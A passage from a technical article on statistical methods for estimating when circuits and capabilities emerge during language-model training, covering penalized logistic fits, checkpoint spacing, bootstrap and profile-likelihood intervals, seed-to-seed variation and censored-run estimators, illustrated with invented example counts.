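Here *I* is the Fisher information matrix for the intercept and slope of the logistic regression. If the curve is so steep that every checkpoint sits on a plateau, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero at all of them. The determinant of *I* then approaches zero and its logarithm falls toward minus infinity, so the penalized fit keeps the slope finite. When only two checkpoints carry information, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a qualifying head and half a non-qualifying head to the counts at each.

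| Counts at 256, 512, 3,000 and 10,000 | Maximum likelihood | Firth midpoint | Firth slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 20, 20 | anywhere from 512 to 3,000 | 1,240 | 4.2 |
| 0, 1, 20, 20 | 512 | 1,060 | 3.6 |
| 0, 0, 19, 20 | 3,000 | 1,470 | 3.6 |

The midpoints are now sensible, and a difference of one head no longer moves them to opposite ends of the gap. The slope of 4.2 in the top row is close to the true slope of 4 only by coincidence. For separated counts, the penalized slope is close to 2 ln 41 divided by the log-width of the gap, so it depends on the checkpoint spacing and not on how gradually the heads switched. If all 20 heads had switched in the same step, the counts and the slope would have been the same.

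Bounding the parameters is another option, and Part I of *The psychometric function* describes a constrained maximum-likelihood method for psychometric curves. Bounding only the slope would not help much here. If the slope can't exceed 20, the fit to 0, 1, 20 and 20 gives a slope of 20 and a midpoint of 593.

### Where to put the checkpoints

Developers who can still choose when to save should know where checkpoints are most useful. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) shows that the best designs for a logistic model need only two measurement points, placed symmetrically about the midpoint. To find them, suppose that the log odds at the two points are −*z* and *z*. The determinant of the information matrix for midpoint and slope is then proportional to [*zp*(1 − *p*)]², which is greatest when

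$$z \tanh(z/2) = 1$$

The solution is *z* = 1.543, which puts the two points at 17.6 and 82.4 percent of the rise. Moving them closer to the midpoint gives more information about the midpoint and less about the slope. Moving them a little farther out does the reverse. Beyond about 8 and 92 percent, the information about both falls.

For the invented model, these points are steps 816 and 1,765. Measuring at those two steps gives a standard error of about 10 percent for the midpoint, close to the 8.9 percent from all 154 checkpoints on Pythia's grid. When a model family's developers published nothing from early training, every available checkpoint usually falls after the midpoint. In that case, the earliest available checkpoint is one of the two best.

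"Locally" means that the best steps depend on the midpoint and slope the researcher wants to estimate. If the true midpoint were 2,400, the checkpoints at 816 and 1,765 would give a standard error of 27 percent. A psychologist can run a short pilot and choose better stimulus levels for the next session, but a training run has usually passed the relevant steps by the time anyone knows when the mechanism appeared.

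Log-spaced checkpoints are a reasonable insurance. If neighbouring checkpoints are δ apart in natural-log step, the standard-error formula becomes approximately

$$\text{SE}(\ln t_{50}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{kN}}$$

wherever the midpoint falls. With *k* = 4 and *N* = 20, saving at every doubling gives about 9 percent, close to the floor that 20 heads allow. The approximation holds roughly as long as the ratio between neighbouring steps is no larger than the 10-to-90 width of the rise, which is a factor of 3 for the invented model. Xu's gap from step 512 to step 3,000 is a factor of 5.9. A rise with a slope of 20 has a width of only 1.25, so even doublings would usually miss it.

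### Training again with more checkpoints

If the saved checkpoints are too far apart where a capability appears, someone with enough computing power can rerun that part of training and save more often. Ai2 did this for the early-training release of OLMo-2 1B. The rerun started from the original step-0 weights but did not match the original run exactly, because training on real hardware is non-deterministic (Ai2, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*). Both releases include checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so researchers can compare the two runs at those steps.

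Such a rerun is similar to the original run but may not be identical, so a circuit that forms at step 3,000 in the rerun may have formed somewhat earlier or later in the original. Matching scores at step 10,000 would be reassuring, but two runs can reach the same score there even if the circuit formed at different steps.

Training can be repeated exactly at small scale. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) continued training a one-layer transformer from saved checkpoints, restoring the optimizer state and replaying a fixed sequence of batches. Truong ran the same continuation twice from early, middle and late checkpoints and required the weights, optimizer state and raw outputs to match bit for bit. Matching accuracy would not have been enough, because two runs that diverge can have the same rounded accuracy.

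Restarting from the last checkpoint before the rise gives small differences less time to grow than rerunning from step 0. Truong cites Kwok and colleagues (2025), who perturbed weights during training and found that sensitivity is high early on and falls sharply afterwards, so a rerun from step 0 passes through the most sensitive period before it reaches the circuit. For the invented model, the rerun would start at step 512 and save a checkpoint about every 100 steps until step 3,000. That takes fewer than 2,500 steps of extra training, but it also requires the optimizer state and the order of the data, which developers don't always publish with the weights.

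## Confidence intervals for the midpoint of a single run

A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies. The width of an interval for the midpoint therefore depends on what counts as a repeat, which could mean testing the same checkpoints on new prompts, measuring other checkpoints of the same run, or training the model again from another seed.

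| What the repeat changes | What one run can show about it |
| --- | --- |
| Test items or random prompts | A great deal, since the same weights can take new tests |
| Measured checkpoints | Something, if developers saved more than the researcher measured |
| Heads | Something, but only if heads switch independently |
| Training seed | Nothing |

The row on heads is the least obvious. In the invented example, 7 of the 20 heads had qualified by step 1,000 and 18 by step 2,000, so this run passed its halfway count of 10 between those steps. A binomial interval instead treats the 20 switching times as a random sample from some distribution and estimates the median of that distribution, so its lower limit can fall before step 1,000. But this model has no other heads to sample, and a new set of 20 would exist only in another run.

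The bootstrap simulates repeated experiments. In the basic version, described in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), the researcher draws *n* observations with replacement from the original *n*, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these estimates are the limits of a 95 percent percentile interval. For an emergence curve, the researcher could resample at least four things.

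### Redrawing the test items

*Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) bootstraps a related curve, accuracy against the number of worked examples in the prompt. It draws test questions with replacement, recomputes the accuracy at every prompt length, finds the bend with a two-piece linear fit, and repeats this 200 times. To estimate when induction heads appear in the same way, a researcher would draw random sequences, recompute every head's score at every checkpoint, count the heads that score above 0.4, and refit the logistic.

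Each resample must draw the questions once and use that draw at every checkpoint. Checkpoints tested on the same questions share the sampling error from the choice of questions, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) warns that treating their results as independent would inflate statistical significance.

This bootstrap holds the weights, heads, checkpoint grid and seed fixed. It is valid if the items are independent draws from the kind of text that matters. If many questions are near copies from one template, redrawing whole templates is better. In the invented example, only heads close to the threshold can change the count. If resampling moves the count at step 1,000 between 6 and 8 and the count at step 2,000 stays at 18, the two-point calculation gives midpoints between 1,114 and 1,213.

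This interval shrinks to almost nothing with enough random sequences. The grid can also make it too narrow. *Stability of In-Context Learning* always places the bend at one of the tested prompt lengths, so all 200 resamples could return the same length and give a zero-width interval, even if the true bend lies between two lengths.

### Simulating counts from the fitted curve

In a parametric bootstrap, the researcher fits the curve, draws a new count at each checkpoint from a binomial distribution with the fitted probability, and refits. *Stereoscopic Vision in the Absence of the Lateral Occipital Cortex* does this 10,000 times for curves of visual performance and analyses each simulated data set in the same way as the real one.

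Wichmann and Hill (2001) prefer simulating from the fitted curve to redrawing the observed yes and no responses. They argue that anyone who fits a curve has already assumed its shape, and that two observers with identical fits should get identical intervals. On the plateau at step 3,000, for example, all 20 invented heads qualify, so redrawing their results always gives 20 again. But in about 29 percent of sets simulated from the fitted curve, with midpoint 1,139 and slope 4.2, at least one head fails to qualify at that step.

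The simulation uses the same grid and curve shape throughout and treats the heads as independent. It also assumes that the fitted parameters are close enough to the true ones, which Wichmann and Hill call the bridging assumption. To test this assumption, they repeat the simulation from eight other pairs of parameters around the estimate and report the widest of the nine intervals.

The assumption fails on Xu's sparse grid. With counts of 0, 1, 20 and 20 at steps 256, 512, 3,000 and 10,000, the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep, with its midpoint at step 512. Counts simulated from that curve vary only at step 512. In 64 percent of the simulated sets, at least one head qualifies there, and the refit puts the midpoint at 512 again. In the other 36 percent, every midpoint between steps 512 and 3,000 fits equally well, and running more simulations won't fix this.

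Wichmann and Hill also compared two designs with six stimulus levels that differed in only one level, which they moved from 75 to 95 percent correct. With 120 trials, this change shrank the widest interval for the midpoint to less than a third of its width. Guessing gives 50 percent correct in that task, so 95 percent correct is about nine tenths of the way up the curve. A checkpoint near the top of the rise is therefore worth measuring even for someone who only wants the midpoint.

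The choice between similar S-shaped curves made little difference to the width of the confidence interval for the midpoint. For the point 20 percent of the way up the curve, it changed the width by nearly a factor of two under one design. A handful of checkpoints can't show which S-shape is right, so there is good reason to be wary of a precise interval for an onset.

### Redrawing residuals, singly or in blocks

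For a continuous score, a researcher can fit the curve, add randomly redrawn residuals to the fitted values and refit. This holds the original fitted curve and the checkpoint grid fixed. It assumes that a residual from one checkpoint could equally have occurred at any other. That is a poor assumption for counts, because a residual from the steep part of the curve could push a count on the plateau above 20.

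Redrawing residuals can also make the interval too narrow, as the invented counts show. These counts differ from the true curve only by rounding, so the residuals are smaller than half a head. A least-squares fit to the five checkpoints up to step 3,000 puts the midpoint near 1,160, and redrawing residuals gives a standard error of only about 1 percent. The resulting 95 percent interval would end below 1,200. It accounts for scatter around the curve but not for the uncertainty from having only 20 heads.

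Redrawing residuals one at a time also assumes they are independent. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so their scores often err in the same direction. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on repeated queries to language models, makes the general point that redrawing dependent observations one at a time removes the dependence and understates the uncertainty.

Resampling residuals in blocks preserves the correlation between neighbouring residuals within each block. *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (2026), a study of simulated ocean circulation, resamples residuals in blocks of ten, generates a new series from them and refits the model, 200 times for each starting point. Every refit uses the settings chosen beforehand, so the paper states that its intervals cover only the estimation noise of the selected configuration.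 A researcher who picked a threshold or a plateau before bootstrapping should state the same limitation.

*Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) points out that block resampling draws the end points of a series less often than the middle ones, because they belong to fewer blocks. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) addresses this by joining the end of the residual series to its beginning. The larger problem is that blocks need long series. The 45 OLMo-2 checkpoints would make only four separate blocks of ten, and a series of five checkpoints is too short to divide into blocks.

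### Redrawing checkpoints

The easiest bootstrap to program treats each checkpoint and its count as one observation and redraws those. It fails badly on short emergence curves. Take the invented model measured at six checkpoints, with 0, 1, 7, 18, 20 and 20 heads at steps 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 10,000. A given checkpoint is absent from a resample of six with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^6 \approx 0.335$$

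Steps 1,000 and 2,000 are both absent with probability (4/6)⁶, or 8.8 percent. The resample then has the same gap as Xu's grid, and the data are separated again. More generally, the fit needs at least two checkpoints with a partial count, and only steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 have one. With the plateau fixed at 20, the possible outcomes are:

| Partial counts in the resample | Probability | Fitted midpoint |
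| --- | --- | --- |
| At least two of the three | 76.8% | between about 1,050 and 1,195 |
| Only step 512 | 7.2% | 512 |
| Only step 1,000 | 7.2% | 1,000 |
| Only step 2,000 | 7.2% | 2,000 |
| None | 1.6% | not determined |

The 95 percent and 90 percent percentile intervals both run from step 512 to step 2,000, because 7 percent of the resamples fall at each limit. Both limits are steps at which a checkpoint exists.

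Redrawing checkpoints doesn't make sense because developers save them by rule rather than at random. A redraw can leave out steps 1,000 and 2,000, but anyone repeating the study on the same grid would include them. Biologists avoid this problem when they measure several replicates at each dose. In *Precise modulation of transcription factor levels identifies features underlying dosage sensitivity*, each of six conditions generally has seven replicates, and the bootstrap redraws replicates within each condition, so no condition drops out. A single training run has only one set of weights per checkpoint, so there are no replicates to redraw.

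### Refits that fail

Discarding the 23 percent of resamples that have no finite slope gives a narrow interval that misses the true midpoint. The remaining midpoints all lie between about 1,050 and 1,195. The discarded resamples have too few checkpoints in the rise, which is when the midpoint is most uncertain.

A paper should report the number of resamples, how many refits had no finite slope because the data were separated, how many did not converge for other reasons, and how it handled each kind. A separated refit usually still places the midpoint at a checkpoint or between two, and the analysis can keep that information. For refits with no usable value, the researcher can compute the limits twice, once with all the failures placed below the other midpoints and once with all of them above. If more than 2.5 percent of the refits have no usable value, neither limit of a 95 percent interval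 is reliable.

Ren and Xia (2019), in *An algorithm for computing profile likelihood based pointwise confidence intervals*, report similar failures in simulated drug trials with 20 patients per dose. The method failed for 2 of 1,000 data sets because the simulated responses followed a U shape, which a logistic can't fit.

When separated checkpoints leave the slope unbounded, it is better to describe the result as consistent with both a gradual change and a true step than to report an interval for the slope whose upper end depends on the software. *The Ignition Index* (2026) uses this description when a step function does not fit clearly better than a sigmoid, although it fits both across a model's layers instead of its training steps.

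### Normal, profile and percentile limits

The normal approximation needs no resampling. The interval is the estimate of ln *t*₅₀ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted back to steps. For the six checkpoints, the standard error is 0.088, which gives limits of 957 and 1,354. Calculating the interval directly on *t*₅₀ gives 941 and 1,336, but the lower limit can be negative if the standard error is large enough.

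A profile-likelihood interval compares fits directly. For every candidate midpoint, the researcher finds the slope that fits best and keeps the candidate if the fit is not much worse than the best fit overall. With θ for ln *t*₅₀, the condition is

$$2\Big[\ell(\hat\theta,\hat k) - \max_k \ell(\theta,k)\Big] \le 3.84$$

where 3.84 is the 95 percent point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The limits are the same whether the calculation uses steps or log steps. This also holds for percentile limits, as long as the refits themselves are the same.

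| Measured steps | Counts | Normal approximation | Profile likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 10,000 | 0, 1, 7, 18, 20, 20 | 957 to 1,354 | 954 to 1,358 |
| 256, 512, 3,000, 10,000 | 0, 1, 20, 20 | none | 512 to 1,517 |
| 256, 512, 3,000, 10,000 | 0, 0, 20, 20 | none | 512 to 3,000 |

With checkpoints in the rise, the two methods agree to within a few steps. Without them, the normal approximation can't be used because there is no finite fit, but the profile still gives limits. In the last row, these limits are exactly the ends of the gap. The upper limit of 1,517 in the middle row depends on the logistic shape. The counts alone allow a midpoint anywhere up to 3,000, but a logistic curve with a midpoint of 2,000 that already has a head at step 512 would probably be too gradual to have all 20 by step 3,000. The cutoff of 3.84 is also a large-sample approximation,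 which is doubtful when the best fit is at the edge of a gap.

Ren and Xia compared confidence intervals from the normal approximation, the profile likelihood and the percentile bootstrap for a four-parameter logistic, with 20 to 100 patients at each of five doses. On the plateau, all three methods covered the true value close to 95 percent of the time. Around and below the midpoint, the normal approximation and the percentile bootstrap generally covered it too rarely, while the profile likelihood stayed much closer to 95 percent. These intervals were for the response at each dose, not for the midpoint, so the results are indirect evidence about how well each method would date a capability or circuit.

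The normal approximation is least reliable when the slope is uncertain, because the midpoint is a ratio with the slope in the denominator. Fieller's method accounts for this uncertainty. In *Effective doses of propofol and oliceridine fumarate for painless hysteroscopy*, the normal approximation puts the dose of propofol that works for 95 percent of patients between 1.840 and 2.605 mg/kg, whereas Fieller's limits are 2.015 and 8.305 mg/kg. The paper reports the narrower interval as the clinically plausible one, which is a weak reason because the wide interval reflects how poorly the data determine the slope. A useful warning sign is Fieller's *g* = (1.96 × SE / slope)², where SE is the standard error of the slope. Fieller's interval becomes unbounded when *g* reaches 1. The value was 0.884 in that study and is 0.16 for the six invented checkpoints.

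Wichmann and Hill recommend bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap intervals, which adjust the percentiles for bias and skew. The correction doesn't help when the bootstrap estimates are concentrated at three checkpoints. *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions* (Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann, 2005) found Bayesian intervals superior to those from maximum likelihood with a bootstrap. A prior on the slope keeps it finite, but if no checkpoints fall within the transition, the interval for the slope will mostly reflect the prior.

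### Heads and checkpoints that move together

All the limits in the table above assume that every head at every checkpoint adds separate evidence, but heads in one layer share their inputs. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* shows how much this can affect a result. In LLaMA-2, retrieval heads have larger query weights on average than other heads. Treating the 1,024 heads as independent gives a *p*-value of 7 × 10⁻⁶ for the difference, while shuffling the retrieval labels only within each layer gives 0.43.

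For a count, dependence among heads shows up as overdispersion. If any two heads' yes/no results at a checkpoint have correlation ρ, the variance of the count is

$$N p(1-p)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

With 20 heads and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times the binomial value, as if there were only 7 independent heads. If the same factor applies at every checkpoint, the standard error of ln *t*₅₀ rises from 0.088 to 0.15 and the interval widens to 848–1,529.

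*Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) presents a method developed for psychologists, and *Psignifit*, a free toolbox from the University of Tübingen, fits a beta-binomial model of this kind. But the model has to estimate the extra variance from scatter around the curve, and five checkpoints show little of that. Ten more checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000 would help less than they seem to, because they would follow the same 20 heads. And if something delays all the heads together, the whole curve moves later with no extra scatter.

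### One run is one replicate

Suppose that a second seed makes every head of the invented model switch 50 percent later. At checkpoints that are also 50 percent later, the counts are identical, and the normal approximation gives an interval from 1,436 to 2,031. It doesn't overlap the first run's interval of 957 to 1,354, though each may be perfectly good for its own run. In symbols, the estimate from run *r* is

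$$\ln \hat t_{50,r} = \mu + b_r + e_r$$

where μ is the average over seeds, *b*ᵣ is the run's own shift and *e*ᵣ is the estimation error. A bootstrap within one run estimates the spread of *e*ᵣ. The shift *b*ᵣ is the same in every resample, so it contributes nothing to the width.

The spread between runs can be very large. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained one OLMo-2 checkpoint 16 times on the same saved responses with random rewards. Accuracy on arithmetic problems started at 13.5 percent and rose to 18 percent on average, but the best run reached 80 percent. An interval computed by resampling test problems within that run would not come close to 18 percent.

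Several recent papers therefore make the training run the unit of replication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) treats a million packets from one network simulation as one experimental unit observed a million times, and advises reducing each run to one number before computing any statistics. *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-memory Recurrent Networks* (2026) tests each model on 1,000 trajectories but counts them as "nested samples, not additional training seeds". *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) applies the same rule to repeated interventions on one network.

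In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) treat checkpoints as repeated measurements of one run. They withheld the training signal for particular skills, such as responding to check in chess, and later restored it at various checkpoints. Their main fit covers 312 of these continuations from only 27 source runs, so they give each source run its own offset in the model.

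A researcher with one run can still report an interval if it is described as applying only to that run. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) says that its intervals "condition on the observed training trajectories". For the invented model, the equivalent would be a midpoint of 1,139 with limits of 957 and 1,354 for this run, assuming independent heads and a logistic curve.

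Bootstrapping over runs requires more than a few runs. With three midpoints, one resample in 27 consists of the earliest midpoint three times, so the 95 percent percentile interval runs from the earliest to the latest. That range contains the median over all seeds only 75 percent of the time. Du (2025) met a similar limit in *When +1% Is Not Enough* when comparing two training methods for a news classifier under three shared seeds. The BCa interval for the improvement ran from 0.76 to 1.20 percentage points, well above zero. But three differences allow only eight patterns of plus and minus signs, so the *p*-value from a two-sided sign-flip test can't be meaningfully below 0.25, however large the improvement.

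## Differences between training runs, and runs in which the mechanism never appears

Measuring the spread between runs requires training the same model several times. For this purpose, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine extra seeds of the small Pythia models at each of five sizes. With the original models, that gives 50 runs, ten per size.

A new seed in this suite changes the text of every batch as well as the starting weights, because the training code shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences. So if two seeds acquire a mechanism at different steps, we can't tell from the ordinary runs whether the starting weights or the text caused the difference. The release lists six extra runs with 160 million parameters, three that vary only the text and three that vary only the starting weights.

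How much the runs differ depends on which event is dated. Van der Wal and colleagues summarized each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five successive states, and recorded when each run left the first state.

| Parameters | Step of the first change of state (average and spread over seeds) |
| --- | --- |
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 |
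| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 |

The zero in the fourth row means that all ten runs changed state at the same checkpoint. The previous checkpoint is at step 1,000, so the true dates could still differ by nearly a factor of two. In the last row the spread exceeds the average, which suggests a few very late runs. That row already leaves out seeds 3 and 4, whose loss spiked during training and whose weights fell back to an earlier state. (These are changes in the weights as a whole, so they don't date any particular circuit.)

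### Fifty runs on a copying task

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues used the 50 runs to estimate when individual capabilities appeared. Their main prompt is a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last token, and the model must supply the missing token. A run has the capability if the correct token is the model's top guess at the final checkpoint. For those runs, they used the binary search described earlier to find when the capability appeared.

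All ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters solved the task, but some seeds at smaller sizes never did. Seeds of the same size succeeded at widely different points in training. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, though this trend needs its own test. The pattern was similar on three other tasks: completing a word that occurred earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Even small models learned to complete the repeated word early in training, whereas most seeds often failed the two-person task at around 124 million parameters.

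In each run that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct token jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. To find out why, they took each head's attention pattern from the checkpoint after the jump and imposed it, one head at a time, on the checkpoint before. They excluded heads that were only turning into attention sinks and kept the 16 with the largest effect. Imposing those 16 patterns together recovered most of the jump. This is good evidence that the new attention patterns produced the new answer, although choosing the heads by their effect on the same prompt makes a large recovery more likely.

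The same model learned different strings at different steps, so a date measured on one prompt applies only to that prompt. All ten of the largest models solved the main prompt, but only seven solved every string in the comparison. In those seven, the sets of 16 important heads for two different strings overlapped by 23 percent on average (heads in both sets divided by heads in either set), compared with about 5 percent by chance.

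Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the models' initialization. The seeds also changed the training text, so the 50 runs can't show that initialization is the cause. The six extra runs could be used to check this.

### Does a success last?

Binary search relies on successes being permanent. Baherwani and colleagues say that they verified this, but they don't report the check, and other results from the same models give reason for doubt.

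Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on standard tests fell between about steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every model size except 410 million parameters, with the largest drops in the smallest models. They also compared each run's multiple-choice answers with its final answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa stayed near 0.5 from step 1,000 to step 10,000, so many answers changed later.

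The clearest counterexamples come from grammar. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject–verb agreement in the ten Pythia 410M runs and in Pythia 1B. Unlike copying, this ability appeared at much the same time in every run. The test used pairs of sentences, and a model had to get both right for the pair to count. For example, it should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinet". Up to step 512 every model preferred the singular verb regardless of the subject, so none got even 2 percent of the pairs right. By step 2,000 the ten 410M runs had a median accuracy of 96.9 percent, with a range from 88.5 to 100.

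By the end of training, the median had fallen to 91.7 percent. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 99.0 percent at step 2,000 to 94.8 percent at the end. The model went from 190 correct answers on the 192 test pairs to 182, so it ended up getting at least eight pairs wrong that it had once got right. A binary search would record those eight as never learned.

Seeds 3 and 4 regressed further, at about steps 83,000 and 123,000, where van der Wal and colleagues had reported the loss spikes. Seed 4 lost a significant part of its agreement ability and relearned it in the remaining steps. Seed 3 kept the behaviour but rebuilt the mechanism. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject of the sentence and counted how many they needed to account for at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. In seed 3 that took 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, none of them among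 the original 12. In seed 4 the number rose from 35 to 255, with one neuron in common. Seed 3's circuit would therefore have two dates of appearance, although its behaviour would have only one.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose a run gives the right answer from step 3,000 to step 20,000, then fails until it recovers at step 90,000. A binary search over Pythia's checkpoints first tests step 66,000, where the run fails, and then tests only later checkpoints. It dates the capability to step 89,500, although the first success came between steps 2,000 and 3,000.

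Testing perhaps ten more log-spaced checkpoints on both sides of the date that the search returns is a safeguard that takes little compute. Runs that fail at the end also need tests at earlier log-spaced checkpoints. The failures on the copying task occurred in small models, which are also the ones whose accuracy dropped in mid-training, so some of the runs that seem never to have succeeded may have succeeded for a while. Testing all 50 runs at all 154 checkpoints would take 7,700 evaluations of one short prompt, and most of the time would go to loading the weights.

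### Success rates that change with size

Ten seeds give only a rough idea of how often a model of a given size succeeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers on counting (250 seeds per size) and addition (200 seeds per size), then tested them on longer sequences than those in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that generalized well and one that hardly generalized at all. On addition, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size.

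In the counting task, widening the network first lowered average accuracy and then raised it. Among runs that reached at least 50 percent accuracy, however, accuracy improved steadily with width. The average depends on both the share of runs that succeed and how well those runs perform, so the dip came from a fall in the share of successful runs.

Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train hundreds of large language models, so they took the Qwen2.5 models, gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture in their main comparison. With 10 percent exam questions, each copy of the 0.5-billion-parameter model either scored close to zero, because it didn't answer in the required format, or scored at least 25 percent, which is what guessing would give. All 80 copies of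 the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25 percent or higher. The copies share their pretrained lower layers, so they may differ less than 80 models trained from scratch would.

All these success rates are from the end of training. The counting runs lasted at most 10,000 steps and the addition runs 30,000, and some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

### Right censoring and the average of the successful runs

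When a run ends without the capability, we know only that it would have appeared after the last step, if at all. Statisticians call this right censoring. In a side experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters for 5,000 steps, and none learned the copying task. They suspect the different training text was the cause. But the ten standard runs, which all learned the task, lasted 143,000 steps, so the short runs may have stopped too soon.

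Leaving such runs out of an average makes a model look faster than it is. Here are invented results for ten runs each of a small and a large model:

| Model | Steps at which runs succeeded | Runs that ended without success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 2,000; 4,000; 8,000; 16,000 | two at step 5,000, four at step 143,000 |
| Large | 2,000; 3,000; 4,000; 6,000; 8,000; 12,000; 16,000; 30,000; 50,000; 90,000 | none |

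The share of small runs that had succeeded was never higher than the share of large runs at the same step. But the small model seems three times as fast if we average the dates of the successful runs, which gives step 7,500 for the small runs and step 22,100 for the large ones. Averaging the logarithms only narrows the gap to 5,700 and 11,200. Both methods include the slow large runs, which raise the large model's average, but leave out the small runs that were slowest or would never have succeeded.

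The text of *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* doesn't explain how its averages account for the failed runs. If the averages leave them out, the results are biased against the paper's conclusion, because the failures occurred among the smaller models and omitting them makes those models look better than they were.

Writing in step 143,000 as the date for every failure is no solution, because the average would then depend on how long someone chose to train. The Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard method in medical statistics, uses a censored run for as long as it lasted and then drops it. At each step where a run succeeds, take the number of runs *n*ⱼ that were still being trained without the capability and the number *d*ⱼ of them that succeed there. The estimated share of runs still without the capability at step *t* is

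$$S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

For the small model:

| Step | Runs still waiting | Successes | Share still without the capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4,000 | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 8,000 | 6 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 16,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.53 |

The two short runs count as runs still without the mechanism at steps 2,000 and 4,000, and drop out of the count by step 8,000. The curve estimates that the mechanism appears in 47 percent of runs by step 16,000. Treating the short runs as failures would give 40 percent, and discarding them would give 50 percent. With only ten runs, the usual approximate 95 percent interval for the 47 percent estimate is very wide, from 12 to 81 percent.

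Half of the large runs had succeeded by step 8,000. The small model has no median date because its curve never falls to 0.5. The models can still be compared by the area under each curve up to step 143,000, which is the average number of steps that a run spends without the capability. This average is about 80,000 steps for the small model and 22,100 for the large one, which reverses the order that the successful runs suggested. The two areas are comparable only if they stop at the same step.

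The method assumes that the reason for stopping a run was unrelated to how likely the mechanism was to appear in it. A shared time limit satisfies this assumption. If researchers stopped two runs because the loss had spiked, the mechanism was probably less likely to appear in those runs than in the others, and the estimate of 47 percent would be too high.

### Turnbull's estimator for interval dates

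The Kaplan–Meier curve also requires the exact step of each success, but checkpoints give only the interval in which it occurred. This hardly matters if every run has the same checkpoints, because the curve is still correct at the checkpoints and is undetermined only between them. It becomes a problem when runs have different checkpoints, so that the intervals overlap.

Suppose the small model's four successes fell between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, 1,000 and 8,000, and 8,000 and 16,000. Turnbull's estimator is the set of probabilities that makes all ten results, including the six runs without success, as likely as possible. The algorithm first finds the narrowest windows that can hold the probability and gives each an equal probability. Then it divides each run among the windows within its interval, in proportion to their current probabilities, recomputes the probabilities from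 the totals, and repeats until they stop changing.

| Window | Estimated share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 to 4,000 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 0 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 0.14 |
| After 143,000, or never | 0.56 |

The run with the wide interval counts as half a run in each of the first two windows, where better-measured runs succeeded. Using the centre of its interval would have put it at step 4,500, where no other run shows evidence of success. The two runs that stopped at step 5,000 are split between the last two rows. By step 16,000, an estimated 44 percent of runs have succeeded.

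The estimate assigns a probability to each window without specifying how that probability is distributed within it, because the checkpoints don't provide that information. With only ten runs, the estimate is also unstable. The zero for steps 5,000 to 8,000 best fits these results, but one more run could change it.

### Whether and when

Two models can differ in how many of their runs ever succeed, in how soon the successful runs get there, or in both. A simple model keeps these apart by writing

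$$P(\text{success by step } t) = \frac{\pi}{1 + (m/t)^{c}}$$

where π is here the share of runs that would ever succeed, *m* is the median date among those runs and *c* describes how closely their dates cluster. A run that succeeds between steps *a* and *b* contributes the probability at *b* minus the probability at *a* to the likelihood, and a run that ends at step *e* without success contributes one minus the probability at *e*.

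This is the usual logistic with π as its upper plateau, so if training stops while runs are still succeeding, a high π with late appearance times fits as well as a low π with early ones. In the small model, no run succeeded between steps 16,000 and 143,000, a ninefold increase in training, which suggests that the curve has levelled off. But only four runs had still not succeeded by step 16,000, and "never" here means "not within 143,000 steps".

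Even with π and *m* estimated separately, the successful runs of two models are not directly comparable, because some runs that would have failed at the smaller size may succeed at the larger one. If these additional successes are slow, the average date among successful runs gets later even though no run has become slower. It is therefore best to report the share of runs that have succeeded by each of a few fixed training steps, alongside the dates of the successful runs.

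### Why averaged curves look gradual

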